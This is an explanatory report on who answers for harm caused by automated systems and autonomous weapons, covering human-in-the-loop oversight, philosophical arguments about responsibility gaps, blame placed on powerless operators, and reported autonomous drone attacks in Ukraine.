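# Accountability for automated decisions: the gap left when humans are removed, and overseers who serve only to take the blame

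## The terms and the two failures

Accountability for automated decisions is a topic in ethics, law and public administration. It concerns who must answer for harm when a weapon, a vehicle or an official computer system acts and no person decided on that particular act. Sometimes nobody has to answer. The usual remedy is to have a person approve or watch what the machine does, but this can fail too, when that person takes the blame for an outcome they had hardly any power to change.

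### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation sort systems by a person's role in each action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system carries it out. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no one approves, watches or can stop the individual action. The overseer is the person whose job is to approve, monitor or override the system's actions.

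The US Department of Defense uses much the same categories in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, and human-supervised weapons have operators who can monitor and halt an engagement. A weapon with the human out of the loop can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. The updated *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy allows such weapons, contrary to some news reports, though they are not yet in widespread development. In a separate note that April, the Congressional Research Service (2026) said it knew of no public sign that the department was using a frontier AI model (the most capable general-purpose kind) in an autonomous weapon.

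The labels depend on which part of the process counts as the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, uses the AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile that fighter aircraft carry, as an example. The pilot finds a track on the aircraft's radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a pre-set volume of air, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and computes an intercept. A human is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but not if it is the final guidance.

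The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" also comfort people more than they should. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) grants that they have an obvious appeal, and attributes part of it to the assurance people get from finding a place for themselves in or on the loop. But a person in that place may have very little time and very little information. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* warns that information often arrives, and decisions often fall due, too fast for any appropriate intervention, and that network delays worsen the problem for remote overseers. Oversight is nominal when it exists on paper but the overseer lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome.

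### Five senses of "responsible"

Causal responsibility is the least demanding of these terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes it from moral responsibility using the case of someone who flips a switch and causes a building to explode. If they had no reason to expect the explosion, their moral responsibility is in doubt. A young child can also cause a fire without being the sort of agent anyone could properly condemn for it.

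Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame. Someone who wires a switch to explosives, knowing that a stranger will flip it, is morally responsible for the blast. Blame is a response that people can direct at anyone, including people who are not morally responsible. For example, a manager might rage at a driver for arriving late even though a flood had closed the only bridge.

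Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it can exist without moral fault. In many legal systems a bakery must pay for the damage when its van driver carelessly hits a parked car, even if the bakery chose and trained the driver well.

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can impose consequences. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article on European government, in which an actor answers to a forum such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A minister who has to defend a failed computer system before a parliamentary committee, and who may lose office over it, is accountable in this sense whether or not the failure was the minister's fault. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences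 is essential, even if nobody ever imposes any, because without it the actor is only supplying information. Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability, since an agency can publish its software's error rates without having to answer to anybody.

Moral responsibility has the strictest conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually name two, which are each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had an adequate degree of control or freedom in acting. The knowledge condition requires that the person was aware of what they were doing. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John seems to be blameworthy only if he is aware of what he is doing,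 what makes it wrong, what may follow from it, and what he could do instead. If he thinks the button is a light switch, he is not aware of what he is doing.

Ignorance is not always an excuse. If a sign above the button gave a clear warning and John never bothered to read it, most philosophers would blame him for his ignorance, and through it for the broken arm. They disagree about what, if anything, he must have foreseen. Some say he must have believed that Mary in particular might break her arm, and others that he need only have believed somebody might get hurt. Many think it is enough that the harm was reasonably foreseeable, even if John did not foresee it.

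The control condition is also disputed. One common reading requires that the person could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that this requirement is too strong, because a man who acts for his own reasons seems responsible for what he does even if, unknown to him, someone was ready to make him do it if he chose not to.

### One air-defence battery in three versions

A fictional missile battery guards an airfield. Its radar tracks every aircraft in range, its software labels each one friendly, civilian or hostile, and its launcher can fire on those labeled hostile. One night the software labels an air ambulance hostile. A missile destroys it and four people die. The three versions of this case have the same hardware and the same error, and differ only in the human's role.

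In the unattended battery, the base commander switches the system on at dusk, and no one approves, watches or can stop what it does afterwards. When the families ask who killed the four, the commander can point to a good test record and say that nothing had suggested this error. The programmers wrote the software years earlier and had never heard of the airfield. The manufacturer met its contract, and the ministry bought a system that had passed its trials. Each had some control and some knowledge, but arguably none had both the control and the knowledge required to be morally responsible for this shooting.

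A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm and no one is morally responsible, although it seems that someone should be. Whether the unattended battery is an example depends partly on the dispute over what a person must foresee to be responsible. If a person must foresee the particular harm, the commander is not responsible. If it is enough to know that such software sometimes mistakes a civilian aircraft for a hostile one, then a commander who knew that and switched the battery on under a civilian flight path knew enough to be responsible.

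An accountability vacuum exists when no person or body can in practice make anyone answer for what happened. It can exist without a responsibility gap. If a procurement official hid bad test results and the ministry classifies the file, the official is guilty but nobody can hold him to account. A gap can also exist without a vacuum, as when parliament questions the minister for a week and makes the ministry pay the families, although no one did anything blameworthy.

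A lieutenant sits at the console of the ten-second battery. A red symbol appears, a clock counts down from ten, and the battery will fire only if she presses a button marked "approve". She has no second radar, no list of civilian flights and no radio. If the symbol is correct and she holds back, people on the base may die. She presses the button. This meets any official description of a human in the loop, and the log contains her name and the time to the second.

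She is causally responsible, since the ambulance would have landed safely if she had kept her hand still. She had some control, but very little, because she could only trust the symbol or defy it with nothing else to go on. Her knowledge was much like John's in the light switch case. She knew she was launching a missile but not that it would hit an ambulance, and she couldn't have found out in ten seconds from a single symbol. Her ignorance would count against her only if she had caused it, for instance by skipping a briefing on how often the symbol is wrong. Otherwise, an inquiry that blames her and looks no further has blamed the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone".

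Punishing the lieutenant to make other officers more careful would not help, because however careful the next officer is, she will still have only one symbol to look at. The punishment therefore fails even by the standard of Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart, who both justified blame by its good effects on later conduct. Critics of their approach have argued that it can justify blaming people whom everyone knows to be innocent.

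In the full-authority battery, the officer has several minutes, a separate radar feed, the civilian flight plans and a radio on the emergency frequency. His orders let him refuse to fire and protect him if he does. If he approves the shot without checking the flight plans, he deserves blame, because he had the power to prevent the deaths and could easily have learned what he was about to do. The same judgment would not apply if he made an honest mistake after proper checks. His position is roughly what advocates of "meaningful human control" ask for.

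The unattended battery and the ten-second battery illustrate different types of failure, rather than two ends of a scale from too little human involvement to too much human responsibility. A responsibility gap exists only if nobody involved is a fitting target of blame, so establishing one means considering everyone. Misplaced blame can be established for one person, such as the lieutenant, without knowing anything about the ministry. Adding a person to the loop is therefore a doubtful cure, because it guarantees that someone will be named in the log but does nothing to make that person the right one to blame.

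Both failures can occur in the same case. Suppose the programmers, the manufacturer, the ministry and the commander in the ten-second battery all have the same excuses as before. The deaths still lead people to look for someone to blame, and although no one deserves it, they blame the lieutenant because she was nearest. Her court martial hides the gap without filling it. If a ministry official had instead known that the symbol was wrong one time in five and bought the system anyway, there would be no gap, because he would deserve the blame, and blaming the lieutenant would shield him from it.

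### Many hands and accountability sinks

Both failures can occur without computers. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for it to any of them. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he extends the problem to oil spills, bank failures and terrorist attacks, and finds both failures in the ordinary ways of dealing with it. When individuals are held responsible, either people who could not have prevented the outcome suffer unfairly, or a senior figure "takes responsibility" and suffers nothing. Holding only the organisation responsible treats its members as all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did.

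Thompson concludes that individuals can still be responsible. His tests are close to the control and knowledge conditions: the person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He then rejects several of officials' common excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because anyone else who did it could say the same, and then nobody could be blamed. "I had no choice" usually means that the choices were unpleasant. An executive who should have known that a subordinate was likely to make a certain kind of blunder cannot plead ignorance of the exact one. By this standard, the people behind the unattended battery have much weaker excuses than they first appeared to have.

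Thompson concedes that even when investigators have traced every individual fault, the faults may add up to far less than the harm. The theorists Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void from fragmented responsibility. In a void, none of the people whose actions combined to produce an outcome is responsible for it. When responsibility is fragmented, at least some of them are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. If a programmer answers for the faulty label, a buyer for the skipped tests and the commander for the choice of site, the families may well feel that no one has answered for the deaths. But this is fragmentation rather than a void, because each of the three still has something to explain.

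Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, reached a similar conclusion by looking at management. His book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) describes "accountability sinks". He explained the term in a Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), as an arrangement that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes a passage in which Davies specifies that a sink must prevent the reactions of the person affected from influencing how the system operates. His standard example is the airline gate attendant who tells a passenger that she has lost her seat. The attendant cannot change the decision, and company policy forbids passing the passenger on to anyone who can. The passenger either shouts at the attendant, who does not deserve it, or walks away furious.

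Software is a convenient accountability sink. *Accountability sinks*, by the blogger 250bpm, describes a credit company whose plastic cards had room for only 24 characters. When employees pointed out that some applicants had longer names, the business team chose to reject those applicants, who never learned why and could not find out who had made the decision.

One of Davies's cases, which 250bpm also quotes, involves no software. In April 1999 a KLM flight from Beijing brought 440 ground squirrels to Schiphol Airport, near Amsterdam, without import papers. Nobody could send them on to the customer in Athens or back to China. On an order from the Dutch agriculture ministry, airport staff put them through an industrial shredder. KLM's management later called the order unethical and said that its employees had acted "formally correctly" in obeying it, yet had made an "assessment mistake". Nobody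 was visibly responsible for the rule, and some of the criticism fell on the staff who had carried out the order. Davies remarks that the only safeguard was a vague hope that the staff would disobey if the result looked grotesque enough, and that it is unrealistic to expect people to follow orders 99 times and rebel on the hundredth.

Davies told Salon that he set out to write an attack on managers who dodge responsibility, then lost about a year when he realised it was too simple. A modern economy cannot run on personal decisions alone, and some decisions should not be personal. A judge, for example, ought to apply the written law rather than personal whims. Davies came to care less about blame than about whether the people at the bottom of a system can still get a message to those who run it. The losing side in court can usually do so by appealing, but the applicant with the long name had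 no one to write to.

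## The philosophical argument that no one is responsible when a machine decides

Thompson answered the problem of many hands by looking harder at each official, assuming that a careful search would usually find someone at fault. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that for some machines such a search would find no one at fault.

### Machines that learn

Matthias starts from how we ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. A manufacturer specifies how a device will behave, usually in a manual, and an operator who follows the manual can predict what the device will do and so controls it. The operator is responsible for what happens if the device works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is solely responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

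Sometimes neither of them is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. Matthias accepts this outcome. What worries him is that learning machines will make such cases common. His argument has six steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had suitable control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives in light of them.
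2. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own rules of behaviour in response to its surroundings.
3. Its designers, manufacturer and operator therefore cannot predict or control each thing it does.
4. So it is unjust to hold any of them responsible for those things.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. There will therefore be more and more harms for which nobody is responsible, and traditional ideas of responsibility cannot deal with them.

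Much of the paper defends the third step by describing how programmers gradually lose control. Someone who writes a conventional program line by line can find and fix any error in it. An expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, may run in an order that its programmer can't follow, but anyone can still read the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only run test cases and check the output. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error, makes testing less reliable because the machine keeps changing afterwards. Its designer also has to let it make mistakes, since it learns from them. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program itself.

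One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but could not have predicted this wait.

But people often blame each other for harms that nobody could have predicted individually. A brewery that knows one bottle in a thousand will burst can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which one. Responsibility depends on whether a person must foresee the particular harm or only harm of that kind, as it did for the commander of the unattended battery. Matthias addresses this question in a footnote, where he says that a statistic about how well most lifts perform doesn't rule out error and so doesn't help settle responsibility.

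Matthias's own medical example counts against his argument. A program looks for lung cancer cells in places that have no senior pathologist, and its designers chose to let it raise false alarms rather than miss tumours. Matthias thinks the programmer is not to blame for a false alarm. That seems right, but the programmer is blameless because he made a defensible choice about a known risk, not because he lacked control.

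### Weapons that choose their targets

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked the same question about war. In his example, an aircraft under the direction of artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had reasons for what it did: perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try. His argument is as follows:

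1. An army fights justly only if it is possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to hold its programmers responsible for what it does.
3. The same is true of the officer who sends it into battle.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other candidate. (Sparrow leaves this step unstated.)
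6. It is therefore wrong to use sufficiently autonomous weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the requirement that someone be responsible on respect for the enemy. The least an army owes the people it kills, he argues, is that someone accept responsibility for the decision, and an army that doesn't do this treats them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The requirement also has practical reasons behind it, since a rule against attacking civilians has to apply to somebody, and courts can't prosecute war crimes if there is no one to charge. Sparrow accepts that war will always include some accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that make this the normal case. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

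The programmers have two defences. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case whoever deploys it anyway takes on the responsibility. If the weapon learns from experience, it may also make choices the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

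Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for the shells that land off target, because he accepted that risk when he gave the order. Sparrow agrees that this reasoning covers the autonomous weapons of 2007, and that it might cover any weapon that was merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chose its own targets, the officer's orders would influence what it did but not determine it. At some point, Sparrow argues, it would no longer be fair to hold the officer responsible for the weapon's choices.

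Sparrow considers whether the machine could be punished by docking its wages, restraining it, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. These would be punishments only if the machine could suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Sending it to war to spare human soldiers would then be pointless, because its death would matter as much as theirs.

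Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so the adults who sent him do not fully control what he does, but he doesn't understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects that machines, for the foreseeable future, will likewise be too independent for anyone else to be responsible for what they do, but not capable enough to bear that responsibility themselves.

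Sparrow also anticipated the reply that a human could approve each attack. He thought this would avoid the problem only until combat became too fast for human approval, enemies learned to jam the radio links, or armies that required human approval began losing to armies that didn't. Even before then, approval might not settle who is responsible. If software turns radar data into icons that mark each aircraft as friend or foe, a pilot who fires at an icon is relying on the software's classification. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the icon is wrong, and the same question applies to the lieutenant in the ten-second battery.

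An army could declare that the officer must answer for whatever the weapon does. Sparrow notes that this would provide someone to hold responsible, but would sometimes punish an officer for things he could not control. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame. His argument thus describes both of the failures this report covers.

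### The desire for someone to punish

Matthias deliberately treated moral and legal responsibility together. John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) separated the question of who should pay for harm by robots from the question of who deserves punishment for it. He thinks the first question has workable answers, such as making companies pay whether or not they were at fault, or compensating victims from a social insurance fund. But these arrangements still leave no one who deserves punishment for the harm.

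Danaher argues that when people suffer harm they look for a wrongdoer to punish, and many philosophers of law think they are right to do so. Robots will cause more harm as they take on more work, even if each robot is safer than the person it replaces, so people will look for culprits among the robots and their makers. But robots lack the mental capacities that punishment presupposes. Danaher holds that people deserve retribution only if they intended the harm or were at least reckless or grossly negligent, and the makers will seldom meet that standard. Large teams build these machines, so any blame that remains will be divided among many people, with little falling on each. The result is a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but there is no one it would be right to punish.

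He supports the psychological claim with evidence from anthropology and experiments. All human societies practice punishment, and experimental subjects will punish people who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. Carlsmith and Darley found that people tend to base punishment on what the offender deserves, including some who say they care more about deterrence.

Danaher concedes that a strict retributivist, who believes that wrongdoers should get what they deserve, has no complaint about this gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. He worries about what people may do when their desire to punish goes unsatisfied, such as finding a scapegoat. He also considers that they may blame the robot, much as Basil Fawlty blames his broken-down car in the BBC comedy *Fawlty Towers* and thrashes it with a branch. Experiments suggest that people blame robots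 more readily when the robots look human. Danaher warns that manufacturers would then have a reason to build humanoid robots that draw blame away from the company.

*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the moral standing of the desire to punish. It uses a debunking argument to try to undermine the retributive intuitions behind Danaher's gap by explaining where they come from. If the argument succeeds, philosophers who endorse retribution have less support for their view. But Danaher's prediction requires only that people have the desire to punish, and they may still find a culprit even if they have no good reason to want one.

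Danaher takes more seriously the suggestion that senior managers should answer for their company's robots much as military commanders answer for their troops. If the rule were public in advance, anyone who entered the business would know what they were accepting and would have a reason to build in safeguards. He grants that this might fill the gap. But a manager who took every reasonable precaution does not deserve punishment just because she is liable under a rule.

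### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the debate has treated several different problems as one. Matthias and Sparrow were writing about what the paper calls the culpability gap, in which nobody is blameworthy for a harm. The paper's example is an avoidable road crash involving an automated driving system. The driver, the carmaker, the software suppliers, the licensing agency and the other drivers whose data trained the system all contributed to the crash, but none of them could individually have predicted or prevented it.

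A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain their own conduct to each other. A doctor who makes a diagnosis with the help of a deep learning system may be unable to tell her patient why she reached it, and the system's designers may not know either. The gap exists even if the diagnosis is correct and harms nobody.

The public accountability gap concerns officials' duty to explain their decisions to a public forum. Case officers used to have considerable discretion over individual benefit applications. When an agency automates its decisions, much of that discretion passes to the programmers who translate the law into software and the analysts who manage the data, many of whom work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors in some US states who could not or would not explain errors in the welfare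 systems they had built. This is close to an accountability vacuum, and a fixed set of rules in a contractor's code is enough to create it, even without machine learning.

The active responsibility gap concerns duties to prevent harm. Some people don't recognise the duty, like a technology manager who believes it isn't her job to consider how her product affects its users' privacy. Others recognise it but cannot fulfil it. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know they must use it lawfully but fail to, because they have had too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

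Some apparent culpability gaps look doubtful once these gaps are distinguished. If the technology manager's indifference leads to harm, she may well be to blame for it, just as John was to blame for not reading the sign above the button. People looking for someone to blame should often find that the fault was a failure of active responsibility.

### Does a commander lack control?

Sparrow's argument depends on the claim that an officer does not control what an autonomous weapon does. Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), denies this. Roughly, he holds that a commander controls an outcome if, across a range of similar situations, it would occur when she gave the order and would not occur when she didn't. She need not determine every detail. A killer who leaves it to chance which of two people will die is responsible for the death, even if he hoped the other one would die.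 Commanders of human troops don't pull the triggers either, and Himmelreich aims partly to show how superiors in general can be responsible because they are in command.

A defender of Sparrow can reply that the commander controls whether there is a risk of a massacre, not the massacre itself. On this view she is directly responsible only for deploying the weapon, and her responsibility for the deaths is derivative. Himmelreich answers a similar worry by arguing that derivative responsibility, if it is a problem at all, has little to do with autonomous weapons. That seems correct, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage is also only derivatively responsible for the deaths it causes.

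His argument, however, applies only to a commander who could have chosen not to deploy the weapon, and only where that choice would have avoided the risk. It also concerns only control, not what the commander knew. It does not show that a junior officer is responsible if she has orders to switch on a system and nobody has told her its error rate.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's own comparison with children to attack the same premise. They agree that a child's partial independence can leave nobody fully responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. Simpson and Müller say that if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, no one was fully responsible for his death. But child soldiers are different, because adults have armed them. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children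 in and around Uganda, brutalised them and led them out to kill. Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for those killings, since they knew what would probably happen.

Kony is an easy case because he wanted the children to kill unjustly, but Simpson and Müller argue that he would be responsible whatever his purpose. It is negligent to give someone a dangerous tool he isn't competent to use, even for a good purpose, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. Officers and politicians are likewise negligent if they deploy a weapon that can't choose its targets competently.

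This is a good answer to Sparrow when the weapon is unfit for its task and its users know or ought to know that. The case is less clear when a commander deploys a weapon that has passed demanding tests and kills fewer civilians than her own troops would. She has knowingly taken a risk, so she has something to answer for, but she may not have done anything wrong.

### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

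Simpson and Müller accept that such killings will happen but deny that this makes the weapon impermissible. They draw on ordinary engineering, where society sets a "tolerance level" for a bridge, meaning how reliable it must be, by weighing the bridge's value against the cost of making it stronger and the harm if it fails. If the bridge collapses in conditions it was supposed to withstand, the engineer, the inspector or a driver who ignored the weight limit is at fault. If it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, there may be no one to blame, because the money needed to make it survive such a flood could do more good elsewhere.

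For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether anyone fell below the required standard. Suppose an antimalarial drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand. One patient's hallucinations don't show that the drug exceeds that limit. The company still knew its product would harm some people, so Simpson and Müller say it is responsible and may owe those people compensation. But it isn't blameworthy if the drug is worth having overall.

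A bridge benefits the people who cross it, whereas enemy civilians never agreed to face killer robots. Simpson and Müller therefore can't rely on a simple count of lives saved. They illustrate the problem with a population of 20 million people, each of whom faces some risk of death, using two policies from the philosopher James Lenman and one of their own:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
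|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shift the risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than an equal reduction, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die than if nothing were done, and those people could reasonably object. Nobody has the same complaint about the unequal reduction, because it makes everyone safer, although some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller argue that killer robots could reduce risk unequally in this way. One side's soldiers would no longer risk their lives, and the other side's civilians would be less likely to die than if human soldiers had attacked. They set two conditions. The robots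 must endanger civilians less than an all-human force would, and the remaining danger must be as low as is technologically feasible. Experts disagree about whether robots in general will meet the first condition, and Simpson and Müller call the question deep and difficult. But they expect some robots to meet both, most obviously where civilians rarely go, such as underwater or in air-to-air combat, and probably also when a robot attacks only armoured vehicles and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures.

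Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they think this way of identifying them comes close to begging the question. Engineers know what reasonable care means for bridges, but the dispute is about whether anyone can set an equivalent standard for a system whose behaviour changes and which several companies and its users all help to shape. The objection restricts Simpson and Müller's principle to systems that someone can test well enough to estimate the risk, but it doesn't refute the principle. People who deploy an untested weapon can't use the comparison with bridges to claim that they took reasonable care.

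Sparrow's argument from respect remains, because even if autonomous weapons lower the risk of death, a grieving family still doesn't know who killed their son or why. Simpson and Müller answer that ideas of respect depend partly on convention, and that people now accept artillery, which also kills at a distance and in large numbers. They expect robots to become just as familiar. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, likewise argues that using autonomous weapons shows enemy combatants the same respect as using accepted weapons. These replies work better against the charge that robot killing is insulting than against the family's demand for an explanation. But whoever chose the weapon and judged its risks acceptable can at least explain that decision.

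### Answering for harm without being to blame

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. They propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This would at least direct attention to a general rather than a lieutenant. But a person probably cannot become blameworthy just by agreeing to be, since a mother who offers to go to prison for her son's robbery does not become guilty of it.

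In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener rejects Champagne and Tonkens's idea that a commander can take on liability to blame and punishment. He argues that people can instead make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system causes, even after it has happened. Someone who does so owes the victims an explanation and perhaps an apology. Kiener's proposal is more plausible, but it depends on somebody volunteering. An organisation could also pressure a junior employee to volunteer, which would hide who had made the important choices.

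Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding someone responsible covers a flexible range of practices, some of which can extend to machines. People can, for example, correct or restrict a machine that causes harm. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* also disputes the view that there would be no appropriate subject of punishment. Sparrow could accept that correcting a machine is useful and still deny that it is punishment, because he thinks punishment requires a capacity to suffer. The disagreement is partly about the word "responsible". If the word covers anything whose behaviour people can usefully correct, there are fewer gaps, but the surrendering soldiers' families still have nobody to blame.

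Danaher later argued that some gaps are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers decisions in which every option sacrifices something of moral importance, as when a hospital has more dying patients than ventilators. Whoever chooses may suffer for it long afterwards. Delegating the choice to a machine could spare people that burden, but only if they don't then insist on finding someone to blame. The argument has some force when the choice is tragic and nobody could have chosen better. But someone has to write or approve the machine's rule for ranking patients. If the rule undervalues disabled patients, the people who adopted it have made an ordinary mistake and should answer for it. An official who wants to avoid blame also has a strong incentive to describe an avoidable choice as a tragic one.

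### What "autonomous" leaves out

The arguments of Matthias and Sparrow both depend on treating what a machine does as its own action. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons rests on an incoherent presupposition. There is a tension in his case, because he excuses the commander on the ground that the weapon makes real decisions, then excuses the weapon on the ground that it falls short of the agency that responsibility requires. Sparrow's best reply is that the combination is possible, since a child soldier does seem to make real decisions without being fully responsible for them. But a machine does not make real decisions merely because its manufacturer calls it autonomous, and Sparrow himself says that the word often means only that a weapon can find its own way to a target.

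Calling a system autonomous can also distract from the people around it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci avoid basing their account on "autonomous systems" because the concept is controversial and may draw attention away from problems with simpler software. The unattended battery's software did, in some sense, choose to fire at the air ambulance. But saying "the system decided" leaves out the people who chose where to put the battery, which aircraft it could attack, how many errors were acceptable in trials and when to switch it on.

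Recent writing on military AI has moved towards these human choices. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US Defense Department institute, warns that confidence scores and validation procedures can act as a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that the violence was technically authorised and not their own. It proposes reasserting the responsibility of human commanders. Elke Schwarz's *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026) argues that no one has yet resolved the responsibility gap in a way that takes wider ideas of moral responsibility seriously. In her view, discussion of "responsible AI" concentrates too much on legal compliance, whereas responsibility means answering to other people as human beings. Both works concern leaders who already have a choice and may use the machine to avoid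 responsibility for it, and neither refutes Sparrow's argument about a weapon that truly chooses its own ends.

### Which premises survive

Matthias's argument doesn't apply to software with fixed rules, since he accepts that programmers can find and correct its errors, though such software can still produce the public accountability gap. A neural network that stops learning before its release is harder to understand, but its makers can test it and estimate how often it goes wrong. Matthias is right that they can't predict each error, but that excuses them only if responsibility requires foreseeing the particular harm, and the bursting bottles suggest it doesn't.

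His argument is stronger for machines that continue to learn in use, because an earlier test may no longer describe the machine that causes the harm. Even then, someone decided to let it keep learning and chose how closely to monitor it. A real culpability gap remains if nobody could reasonably have anticipated that kind of harm, or if everyone took proper care and the risk was worth taking. Simpson and Müller have shown that gaps of the second kind can be morally acceptable.

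Sparrow's claim that punishment requires a capacity to suffer is convincing, and it means that a machine can't be held responsible unless someone shows that it can suffer. His claim that commanders can't fairly be blamed fails for weapons that pursue ends set by people, provided that the commander knew the risks and was free to hold the weapon back. If either condition isn't met, we have to look instead to whoever gave the order or hid the test results. His claim would be much stronger for a weapon that could revise its own ends, although Simpson and Müller would still blame those who had armed it. The requirement that someone be to blame for every death is too strong even for human armies, as Sparrow's own allowance for accidents suggests. It is still reasonable to require, for every system, that someone with the power to withhold the machine explain why they used it.

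## Legal responsibility for weapons that select their own targets

An officer who could have held a weapon back may owe an explanation for what it did, even if he broke no law. A prosecutor must prove each element of a particular crime to convict him. Different rules apply to his superiors, the state he serves and the companies that built the weapon, so a case that fails against one may succeed against another.

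### Two attacks in Ukraine

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, claimed that his drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test without human direction. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to about mid-2024 and places it near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut. According to an earlier report in Small Wars Journal (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two soldiers died.

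This account rests largely on Kokhanovskyy's word. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that he told New Scientist the drones had no communication link and sent back no video, so only a witness, a second drone or the bodies could confirm the deaths. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the story. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, and he wants Ukraine to change its rules, which prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* also mentions autonomous killings by Ukrainian quadcopters in 2024, in a sentence about an interview with Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, but it is unclear whether he was the source.

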